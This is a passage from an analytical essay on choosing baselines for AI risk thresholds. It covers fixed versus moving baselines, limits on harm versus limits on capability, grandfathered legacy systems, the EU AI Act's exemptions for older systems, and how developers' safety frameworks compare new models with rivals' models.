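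Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take a sentence or two in a policy and would make existing reports much easier to compare. Preparing to reduce aggregate risk would take far more work, because someone would have to track the total and decide in advance what level is unacceptable, though a developer could still use a post-AI baseline.

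Post-AI comparisons remain common advice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends comparing open models with existing tools and proprietary models, and reserves the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed ones. Under this rule, a model that would have faced the most intensive testing in January might need only standard tests in December because other companies had since released better models. A criminal could do the same things with it in both months. A supporter of a fixed date would object that nobody ever judged the rise in risk between January and December.

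### How a moving baseline can miss an acceleration

A fixed date matters most when the worry is the speed of change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that every AI company could share. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies when, for at least three months, a model causes progress at least five times faster than an earlier trend. The paper fixes the period used to calculate that trend, because a trend that kept updating would rise as progress sped up. If the rate of progress doubled every year, it would be 2, 4 and then 8 times the original rate, crossing the threshold in the third year, but it would never cross if each year were compared with the one before, because it would always be only twice as fast.

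Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using approximate scores from the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and about 134 days later, in April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 161, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, which they took from two older Anthropic models, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of five times.

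The acceleration measured from these scores depends heavily on the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 came out between these two models and scored 152. Scores rose at about 35 points a year from the earlier model to Opus 4.6, and at 54 points a year from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The later rate is 3.3 times the fixed trend but only about 1.5 times the rate just before it. The intervals are only 73 and 61 days long, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

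Fixing a date stops the baseline from drifting afterwards, but a developer can still choose a convenient date at the start. Anterola and colleagues consider a trend from 2018 to 2024 and one from 2024 alone. If progress was already accelerating, the 2024 trend is steeper and the threshold is harder to reach. OpenAI's policy, which they quote, uses the tools of 2021 as its reference for biological and chemical weapons and the progress of 2024 for AI research.

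### Changes that AI did not cause

Many things besides AI will have changed since any fixed date. Laboratory equipment gets cheaper, criminals move into new markets and defenders repair old weaknesses. The invented figures below show how these changes can lead an assessor to overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on risk.

| What else has changed | Harms at the fixed date | Harms today without modern AI | Harms today with modern AI |
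|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have cheaper equipment | 100 | 130 | 150 |
| Defenders have improved | 100 | 70 | 95 |

In the first row, harm has risen by 50 since the fixed date, but AI caused only 20 of that increase. In the second row, harm has fallen by five since that date, although AI adds 25.

The usual solution is to hold only the AI fixed. The assessor then compares today's world with a version of it that has the AI of 2023 but is otherwise up to date. Alaga and Chen's definition allows this, since a world "without modern AI systems" can still have modern laboratories. This answers the objection, but the comparison is now with a world that never existed, so no historical record can supply the figures in the middle column.

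The middle column also gets harder to fill each year. Researchers who want a comparison group without language models already have to block AI tools and AI-generated search answers, but they can't remove what participants learned from AI at school or work, or identify the web pages people wrote with its help. Open models from 2023 are easier to preserve, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them again.

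Researchers could keep old results instead of rebuilding old conditions. A trial from 2023 gives a success rate for people without modern AI, and later trials could use the same tasks. Researchers could also link successive trials, much as statisticians link price indices. If each of three generations of models makes success 1.3 times as likely as the one before, success becomes 1.3³, or about 2.2, times as likely as at the start. But the errors also multiply. If every estimate is 20% too high, the linked figure is 73% too high. Linking also assumes that the tasks still represent the danger. This reply keeps a fixed date usable for some years, but the objection becomes stronger with time.

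### When other developers do not follow

A developer that compares its models with what was available in 2023 may have to pay for safeguards that its rivals leave out. It then loses business and may prevent little harm, because criminals can use a rival's model instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, raises this objection to static baselines in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

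Williams and colleagues point out that high safety standards can also bring commercial benefits. A company with a good reputation may win customers and recruit staff more easily. It may also be better prepared for future regulation and suffer less when something goes wrong. But these benefits may not cover the cost, and a company in a close race could decide not to wait for them.

A better reply is to hold every company to the same standard. Anterola and colleagues therefore want common minimum thresholds, which each company could choose to exceed with stricter ones of its own. They concede that no existing body could enforce these minimums. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, penalises a developer for departing from its own safety framework but not for missing a shared minimum. The objection therefore stands as long as the standard is voluntary, whether that standard is a limit on harm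 or a fixed date.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk. For example, the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too risky without further measures, such as being able to break into a well-defended network on its own.

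Other industries already have risk thresholds. One example from Koessler and colleagues is the American rules on rocket launches, which allow 10⁻⁴ expected casualties among the public per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. An operator can't apply the full limit to each hazard separately, because it covers debris, toxic releases and blast together. If debris accounts for 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, only 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ remains for the other hazards.

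Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. But they also consider them harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use a model of how the harm would happen to work out the matching capability threshold, and rely mostly on the capability threshold when making decisions.

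The invented criminals from the previous section, whose 200 attempts a year succeed 5% of the time and cost $1 million per success, show how the derivation works. Suppose that a regulator lets AI add at most $4 million to their baseline of $10 million a year. If AI changes only the chance of success, *p*, then

200 × (*p* − 0.05) × $1 million ≤ $4 million, so *p* ≤ 0.07

Experts would next look for a test task that marks this point. If a model could solve the task, attackers using that model would succeed more than 7% of the time. Solving the task would become the capability threshold.

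This result depends on the number of attempts staying the same. In the earlier example, AI also raised the number of attempts from 200 to 360. Even if the chance of success stays at 5%, harm then rises to $18 million, and the increase is twice what the regulator allows. A model could therefore push harm over the limit without making any single attack more effective, and a test of its attack skill would not detect this.

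Exceeding the limit need not lead to a ban. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) prefer to state the tolerable risk as probability times severity over a period, such as a maximum chance of a given amount of damage in a year. Once that tolerance is set, each level of capability requires a minimum level of safeguards. Here the safeguards would have to prevent half of the additional $8 million.

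### Limits that still need a baseline

A limit on harm avoids the choice of baseline only if it applies to total harm. For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase that AI causes, which has to be measured from a baseline. They would state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

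Koessler and colleagues also say that the right baseline is often unclear. It could exclude current AI systems or include them, and if it includes them, it could count a company's own models or only those of its competitors. It could even count models that competitors are expected to release. They warn that every company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A regulator who allows each new model to add $4 million a year in harm may not limit the total for long. If the baseline is always the world just before the release, ten models could add $40 million a year. MEM, the railway rule that caps the risk from each technical system separately, has a similar gap. To close it, the regulator must either limit the total or measure every increase from the same fixed starting point. In practice, a limit on the harm from AI therefore often needs a fixed date as well.

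### Separating baseline harm from AI-enabled harm

Anterola and colleagues attempted this separation for cybercrime, applying the method of Murray and colleagues to each type of attack and adding up the differences. For phishing and stolen accounts, the figures are:

without AI: 80 million × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion a year

additional attempts with AI: 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

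Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion in harm from ten types of attack. They set most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and chose baseline values for the ten types that would add up to $500 billion. They compare the added harm with a $1 billion figure from SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while their estimate is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes.

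The estimated added harm of $67.9 billion can sound mild or alarming, because it is about 14% of the pre-AI baseline but 68 times the $1 billion reference. Less capable models that could not complete a long attack would already add an estimated $49.9 billion. An assessor who used those models as a post-AI baseline would therefore report an increase of $18 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

The total depends on several choices in the calculation. Anterola and colleagues leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. If defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. They also apply the higher success rate only to the additional attempts. If the original 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, the total would rise by $16 billion.

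The $500 billion baseline is meant to be a figure without AI, but it may already include some harm from AI because it comes from an estimate made in early 2026, when criminals had been able to use language models for years. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the added harm between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. Even at the low end, the assumptions about AI would have to overstate its effect about 14-fold for the added harm to fall below the $1 billion reference.

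To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut harmful exposure to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access allows. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a target for auditors, because nobody has shown that any existing system of safeguards achieves it.

Anterola and colleagues don't derive their proposed threshold for cyberattacks from this calculation, and they write that it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. The threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with the computing budget fixed in advance and enough trials to rule out a lucky result. None of the models they list from before April 2026 completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

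That makes the threshold more robust but leaves it unconnected to any limit on harm. If models that fail the simulated attack already add $49.9 billion a year in harm, a capability threshold derived from a $1 billion limit would have to be much lower. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving the threshold from such a limit, but that method has not yet produced the threshold, even for the kind of misuse with the most data.

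### Limits from nuclear power and defence

Comparisons with older technology usually make it easier for a new AI system to pass, but Khlaaf and West (2025) use them to set a stricter standard. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI systems in nuclear and defence engineering should have to meet the risk thresholds already accepted in those fields. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

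Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the quantitative study of risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths per million people per year (10⁻⁴ per person), comparable to the everyday risks that people normally accept. The design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

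Starr also argued that when such limits are set, engineers should estimate the risk and, in a democracy, public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now do both, and that they justify looser standards by pointing to a race with China. Khlaaf and West reply that Starr's limits date from an earlier arms race, with the Soviet Union, and that unreliable AI in military systems would weaken the country that adopted it.

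Khlaaf and West describe the substitution as partly a matter of vocabulary. AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering, where a safety case is a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and West say that developers use the term for claims that nobody can check against an accepted threshold, so the system appears to meet a standard it has never been tested against.

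Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, and because a safety assessment concerns the harm a system causes while doing its job, not how well it does the job. The automated car that outperforms the average driver but hits road workers illustrates their concern.

Their argument works best where AI replaces part of a system that has a well-defined use and an existing limit. If the control system of a reactor may fail dangerously no more than once in 10,000 years, an AI replacement should meet the same limit, even if it outperforms both its human operators and every other AI model. A general chatbot has no such limit or well-defined use. Its worst harms may depend on what a criminal decides to do with it, which a limit on equipment failures does little to address. The Frontier Model Forum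 names both general purpose and deliberate misuse as differences between advanced AI and industries such as aviation.

Khlaaf and West therefore make a strong case that AI in reactors and weapons should not get a looser limit than the equipment it replaces. For general models, their case is mainly about who should set the limit. Surprisingly, Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most appropriate people to define risk thresholds.

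### Estimating events that have hardly ever happened

The main objection to absolute limits is that nobody can tell whether a model complies with them. Chen and colleagues call such limits ideal in theory but rarely workable in practice. Biological weapons are the hardest case. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a threshold for these weapons and concluded that it was not yet possible, because the modern record contains almost no successful sophisticated attacks. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed at each stage, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

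The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is too strict to verify by flying an aircraft and waiting, so engineers use fault trees, which break a disaster into smaller failures that they can test. If a disaster requires two parts to fail independently in the same hour, and the parts fail once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews fault trees and related techniques and argues for similar modelling of AI, with explicit pathways from a hazard to a harm and an estimate for each pathway.

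The method depends on good estimates for each part. Anterola and colleagues estimated in two ways how often an AI-assisted attack would take over a company's network. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gave 8.4%, while the simulated attack gave 60%. They leave this sevenfold difference unresolved. Engineers may have decades to collect failure data on an aircraft part while it is in service, but AI developers replace their models within months. Developers can use a fault tree to find which estimate matters most, but they have to get that estimate from elsewhere.

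Regulators could still use a limit by putting the burden of proof on the developer. An operator who can't show that a reactor meets its limit doesn't get permission to run it. For a general AI model, this rule avoids false reassurance, but a strict limit might block almost every release, including many harmless ones. The usual compromise is to use capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as standing in for criteria on acceptable risk. Developers can test for a capability today, but the test doesn't show how much harm the capability would cause.

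The objection that total harm is hard to estimate applies to the marginal view as well as to absolute limits, because the harm a model adds is the difference between two estimated totals. Data on cybercrime are good enough for rough comparisons with a limit, at least when the estimated harm is many times the limit. A regulator could also set a limit on expected deaths from biological weapons, but would have no reliable estimate to compare with it.

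## The view that old automated systems should face the same scrutiny as new ones

If a regulator applies a limit on harm only to new systems, old ones that exceed it can stay in use. Some people think this makes no sense, and that software that has sorted job applications for twenty years should have to pass the same tests as a language model that might replace it.

The best argument against equal scrutiny is that old software has already passed a longer test. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed death-rate limits for nuclear power, argued that society adjusts its technologies by trial and error. People see accidents and then complain, sue, vote or buy something else, until risk and benefit reach a balance that most of them accept. An analyst can therefore use accident records to work out what risks people tolerate. Economists call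 such evidence revealed preference, because it comes from what people do rather than what they say in surveys.

Starr measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure. He measured benefit as the money people spent on an activity they chose or, for risks they did not choose, the income the activity brought them. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. The risk they tolerated rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. An engineer could use such patterns to set a risk target for a new technology before it had caused any deaths. Starr conceded that historical data cannot separate what is best for society from what society has traditionally accepted.

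### Asking people about the risks they live with

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, surveyed 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, or their spouses. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, nuclear power, vaccinations, handguns and power mowers. One group scored the benefits to society and another scored the risk of death. Both groups then judged how much safer each item would have to be before its risk was acceptable, or how much riskier it could become. They also rated the items on nine qualities, such as how new the risk was, how well science understood it and whether people faced it voluntarily.

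The risks and benefits that participants perceived had little systematic relationship, and participants generally judged current risks to be unacceptably high. If society had already struck the balance that Starr described, they should have rated the riskier items as more beneficial and been fairly content with current risks. Only the level of risk they said they would accept rose with benefit. Participants therefore agreed with Starr that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, but not that existing technologies had reached the right level.

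The survey's participants were few and similar to one another, and they didn't have to act on their opinions. Someone may want safer cars and still refuse to pay for one. The small, uniform sample is less worrying than it seems, because a repeat of the survey almost forty years later, with a more varied group of Americans, produced practically the same ranking of perceived risks.

People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. A borrower who dislikes credit scores can't avoid them if every lender uses them. Starr's argument is much stronger for lifts and aircraft autopilots, whose accidents are visible and lead to investigations and repairs. Long use of a system is therefore better evidence that people accept its risks when they could see its harms and do something about them.

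### Standards for old risks and screening for new ones

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes how American law has often treated old and new risks differently. Agencies set standards for old risks, and companies carry on as usual until an agency has evidence of a danger and writes a rule against it. Agencies screen new risks, so a company must first get permission by proving that its product is acceptable, and the agency can refuse simply because it doesn't know enough.

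Screening also moves the cost of testing to the company. In Huber's example, the tests for a new pesticide might cost $20 million. A manufacturer that expects to earn only $19 million from the pesticide will never submit it, even if it is completely safe. Laws on old risks usually limit the costs that an agency may impose, while laws on new ones rarely do. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a standard for cotton dust that, by the workplace safety agency's own estimate, would leave 15% of textile workers with the lung disease byssinosis. A stricter standard would have cost the industry too much.

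This division can keep a worse product in use. The Food and Drug Administration banned acrylonitrile plastic bottles because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. Before plastic bottles arrived, exploding glass ones had caused tens of thousands of injuries a year in the United States, but the agency had no legal power to compare the two kinds of bottle. It also could not have approved the sweetener aspartame just for being safer than saccharin.

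Huber attributes the double standard mainly to politics. Makers and users complain about the cost when legislators restrict an old product, but when legislators keep out a new one, consumers mostly don't notice losing something they have never had.

Another of Huber's examples is that regulators set standards for cars but screen aircraft. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Americans in 1982–86 were 70 times as likely to die on a car journey as on a scheduled flight over the same route, so the more dangerous technology had the looser regulation. But aircraft may be so safe partly because regulators screen them, in which case the figure supports regulating cars more strictly rather than relaxing the rules for aircraft.

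Equal scrutiny can mean stricter rules for old systems or looser rules for new ones, and Huber mostly favored the second. He wanted agencies to compare a new product's risk with the risk of whatever it replaced, which is close to the marginal view. His proposal rests on his belief that new products are almost uniformly safer than old ones and usually replace them instead of adding to them. That belief fits plastic bottles better than chatbots, which may take over some of a search engine's work but also do many things no search engine did.

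### What happened with old power stations

From 1971, federal standards under the Clean Air Act limited the sulphur dioxide that new American power plants could emit. Existing plants were exempt, or "grandfathered", and came under state rules that were often looser. An owner who modified an old plant enough to raise its emissions could lose the exemption, so owners had a reason to patch up old plants and keep them running.

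In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found that generating units that had started by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much as newer units. Grandfathering explains only part of the gap. The older units burned mostly coal, while many newer ones burned gas, which contains far less sulphur. The 1978 date also doesn't match the legal cut-off. But fewer of the older units had pollution controls, decades after the law had begun to require them on new plants.

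An invented example shows how a strict rule for new plants can raise pollution. An old plant produces power at $40 per megawatt-hour. A new plant would produce it at $38, or at $45 with a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the smoke. Adding a scrubber to the old plant would raise its cost to $50.

| Who must fit a scrubber | The owner's cheapest choice | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | New plant without a scrubber, $38 | 20 |
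| New plants only | Old plant as it is, $40 | 36 |
| All plants | New plant with a scrubber, $45 | 10 |

At these prices, a rule that covers only new plants gives the worst result because it makes the old plant the cheapest option. If a new plant without a scrubber cost $42 instead, the owner would keep the old one with or without the rule, so the rule would do no harm.

### When an exemption for old systems makes sense

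Grandfathering has a reasonable defence. Owners invested in their equipment under the rules of the time, and companies will be reluctant to invest if they expect lawmakers to change the rules afterwards. Refitting an old system also usually costs more than building the same protection into a new one. A hospital might have to replace a whole computer network because one diagnostic program can't keep the logs that a new law requires.

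Old systems also have an operating record, which a new system lacks on its first day. If a system has run for *n* hours without a given kind of failure, and conditions stay the same, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. A hundred identical lift controllers that run for ten years add up to 8.76 million hours. If none has caused a fatal accident, the rate is probably below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

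The same formula shows the limits of the record. To support the European railway limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the controllers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A record also contains only the harms that somebody noticed. Hiring software could reject thousands of good applicants over ten years and still appear to have a clean record.

Reliance and the cost of refitting are good reasons to give the owners of old systems more time, or sometimes a looser standard. They are weaker reasons to exempt those systems from testing and reporting, which cost much less than refitting. If an old system has a good record, its owner should be able to produce it.

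### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People may also prefer an existing system simply because it exists. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested this preference in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), using questionnaires given mainly to students. In one question, participants imagined they had inherited a large sum and had to choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other participants read that much of the inheritance was already in one of these investments, and that taxes and fees for moving it would be insignificant. An investment tended to attract more people when the money was already in it, which the cost of switching could not explain. From their overall results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an incumbent would beat an otherwise equally popular candidate by about 59% to 41%.

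Zeckhauser later applied similar concerns to public policy in *Risk Within Reason*, written with Kip Viscusi. The paper argues that society often gives too much weight to the risks of frontier technologies and puts too little effort into reducing familiar risks, such as those from cars and diet.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. The test is to ask people who think it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present amount is at or near the best one, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, they may just be attached to what they have.

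Suppose a bank's scoring software decides 80% of loan applications and staff decide the rest. Customers object to raising the software's share to 95% because the software can't consider an applicant's explanation, and to cutting it to 50% because staff are slower and may be prejudiced. Both objections are sensible, but together they imply that 80% is about right.

The bank would have a good answer if it had tried all three shares and found 62 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications at 50%, 50 at 80% and 58 at 95%. Bostrom and Ord also accept answers based on the cost of changing or the danger of an irreversible mistake. But if a manager chose 80% in 1998 because that was all the bank's computers could handle, that share would still be the best today only by coincidence.

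Bostrom and Ord add a second step for people who appeal to the cost or risk of change. Suppose a computer fault forces the bank to cut the share to 50% for two years, and everyone gets used to it. If people would rather stay at 50% after engineers repair the fault, they probably never had a strong reason to prefer 80%.

The test doesn't show whether the share of automated decisions should rise or fall, and it doesn't work on every objection. Someone who thinks a machine should never refuse a person a loan wants that share to be zero and isn't attached to its present level. But the test is a useful check on a regulator who would reject a new scoring system without ever having examined the old one.

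### Old techniques in the EU's definition of AI

Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a statistical technique that is decades older than today's chatbots. It multiplies facts about an applicant, such as income and past defaults, by weights learned from earlier borrowers, and turns the total *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The European Union's AI Act applies to a system only if it "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain what this excludes:

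- Systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation. Linear and logistic regression appear here, as does a learned shortcut for simulating clouds within a weather model.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database or displaying sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, which are fixed rules for finding a good enough answer. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions.
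- Simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

The Commission's main reason is that these systems have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. For the optimisation group, it adds that a system may count as basic data processing if it has been "used in consolidated manner for many years". The guidelines treat age as only an indication and do not exempt old techniques in general. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules collected from doctors, count as AI, as do spam filters that learn from labelled emails.

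The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the same wording in the first version of the guidelines, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the length of use "should be irrelevant". Lawyers also found it unclear why some systems "infer" and others infer only "in a narrow manner", according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). The final text has similar problems. It lists search methods among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that works by searching.

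The ICCL is right that a system's age should not exempt it from scrutiny. Long use may suggest that a technique is simple, but a regulator can check that directly, and even a simple formula can lead to an unfair loan refusal. The ICCL's reading of what the guidelines mean for credit scoring is also plausible. It points out that the Commission excludes systems that only make a computation more efficient, and contrasts them with systems that adjust how they make decisions. On this reading, the Act covers logistic regression when it is used to help decide who gets public benefits or, presumably, a loan, but not when it is used to speed up a simulation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

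### AI systems already on the European market

A system that counts as AI may still be exempt from the Act's main duties because of its age. The strictest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. These providers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Under the original law, a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 was exempt from these duties until its design changed significantly.

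The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, following delays in appointing national authorities and publishing technical standards, according to Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The resulting EU law, also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and moved the exemption's cut-off to match, by 16 months for some systems and two years for others. Providers of older AI that generates text, images, sound or video got a shorter extension, until 2 December 2026, to start marking its output. The Commission had proposed a date two months later, according to Van Eecke and Eastwood's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025).

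The 2026 law amended the rules but left two deadlines unchanged. One, in the European Union's *Article 111*, covers the EU's own large computer systems. A guide to *Article 111* explains the other, which covers general-purpose models.

| Type of system | Exempt if on the market or in use before | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, in a listed use such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | After a significant design change |
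| High-risk, in a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | After a significant design change |
| High-risk, intended for public authorities | The date for its type above | By 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
| AI parts of the EU's large computer systems | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of text, images, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for marking output |

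The Act's bans apply to systems of any age. The Act excludes military systems, including air defences that have long been able to fire automatically. Most EU requirements for social media feeds are in a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

The exemption applies to a system's design. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in the law's preamble that if a provider lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore sell identical copies in 2035, while a rival that launched a safer system in January 2028 would have to meet every requirement.

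*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the exemption for systems launched before the deadline "a loophole". He warned that companies would have a reason to launch their riskiest systems in time to qualify, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring system that might stay outside it indefinitely.

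The incentive is real, but a provider that wants to keep the exemption has to avoid significant design changes, which is hard in a field where customers expect frequent improvements. If authorities count even small changes as significant, most exemptions may end within a few years, but if they count only large ones, providers can make smaller updates freely and stay exempt. Either way, a provider has a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer, much as the owner of an old power plant did.

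The Council justifies the changes by saying that providers need time and that standards and supervisory authorities are not ready. These are good reasons for a later deadline, but they don't explain why a private employer's unchanged hiring system should be exempt forever when the same system must comply by August 2030 if it is intended for a public authority. Lawmakers could set a deadline for private users too and still give the owners of old systems several years to adapt.

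## Which reference points AI developers and AI laws have chosen

The EU's exemption for older AI systems depends on dates that lawmakers chose. For new models, lawmakers have mostly let developers choose the baseline in their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

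The baseline affects which risks these frameworks cover, before a developer sets any threshold. The Frontier Model Forum considers the frameworks most useful for risks where a new model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools", such as search engines. If a search engine already gives criminals the same help, a developer may leave the risk out of its framework.

The table shows the main comparison in each of the six. Anthropic's entry comes from the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The other four are as they stood in October 2025.

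| Developer | Compared with | Test | Do rivals' models count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons | Could a well-funded team do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists? | Not for this threshold, but they can help justify a decision to go ahead |
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021, for biological and chemical weapons | Does the model give novices meaningful extra help? | Not for this threshold, but they can justify weaker safeguards |
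| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | Are the new model's capabilities meaningfully different? | Yes, when the company sets security levels |
| Meta | Everything else available, including other advanced models | Would the catastrophe happen without this particular model? | Yes |
| Microsoft | Tools and information currently available | How much capability does the model add? | Yes, if their weights are open |
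| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Does the model give "material" uplift beyond these? | Unclear |

OpenAI's text is the oldest one known to still be in use. In May 2026, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). In August it applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

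### One model under four tests

Suppose a small, well-funded team wants to carry out a dangerous laboratory project. Using only internet search without AI answers, it has a 10% chance of success. The best models of 2023 would raise this to 12%, today's best open-weight model to 21%, and one developer's closed model to 24%. A rival developer is about to release a model that would raise the chance to 25%.

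| Test | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2023 baseline | 12% | 25% | Dangerous: the chance has doubled |
| "Uniquely enable" | 24% | 25% | Not dangerous: the rival's model would do almost as well |
| Open-weight models | 21% | 25% | Borderline: the chance is a fifth higher |
| Internet search | 10% | 25% | Dangerous: the chance is two and a half times as high |

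The results are only "likely" because the frameworks do not define words such as "material" and "meaningful" numerically. Anthropic's test is also about replacing a scarce specialist, so an assessor would have to judge whether a rise from 12% to 25% amounts to that. The result for internet search depends on whether Amazon's phrase "existing tools" includes other companies' chatbots. If it does, the model is compared with 24% and passes easily.

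Microsoft's wording commits it to less than Meta's does. Microsoft considers uplift over open-weight models as one part of a wider assessment, so its staff could still decide that a model with little uplift is too dangerous. For Meta, the comparison is decisive, because a model reaches its "critical" threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that model.

If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can say under that test that the catastrophe would happen without its own model, because the other company's would be enough. Taken literally, the test counts neither model as critical, although withholding both would prevent the harm. Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Every mine owner can argue that the worker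 would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A company could avoid the problem by asking whether its model would be enough to enable the catastrophe, instead of whether it is necessary.

### How the developers have changed their wording

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025, but kept a narrower provision under which it may lower the security around a model no more capable than others already available.

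The wording of that provision also changed. The February text that the Frontier Model Forum quotes required that the other models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September text that Williams and colleagues quote requires only that they have weaker security, so a rival's model that had helped someone carry out a serious attack could apparently serve as the baseline, which the February text ruled out.

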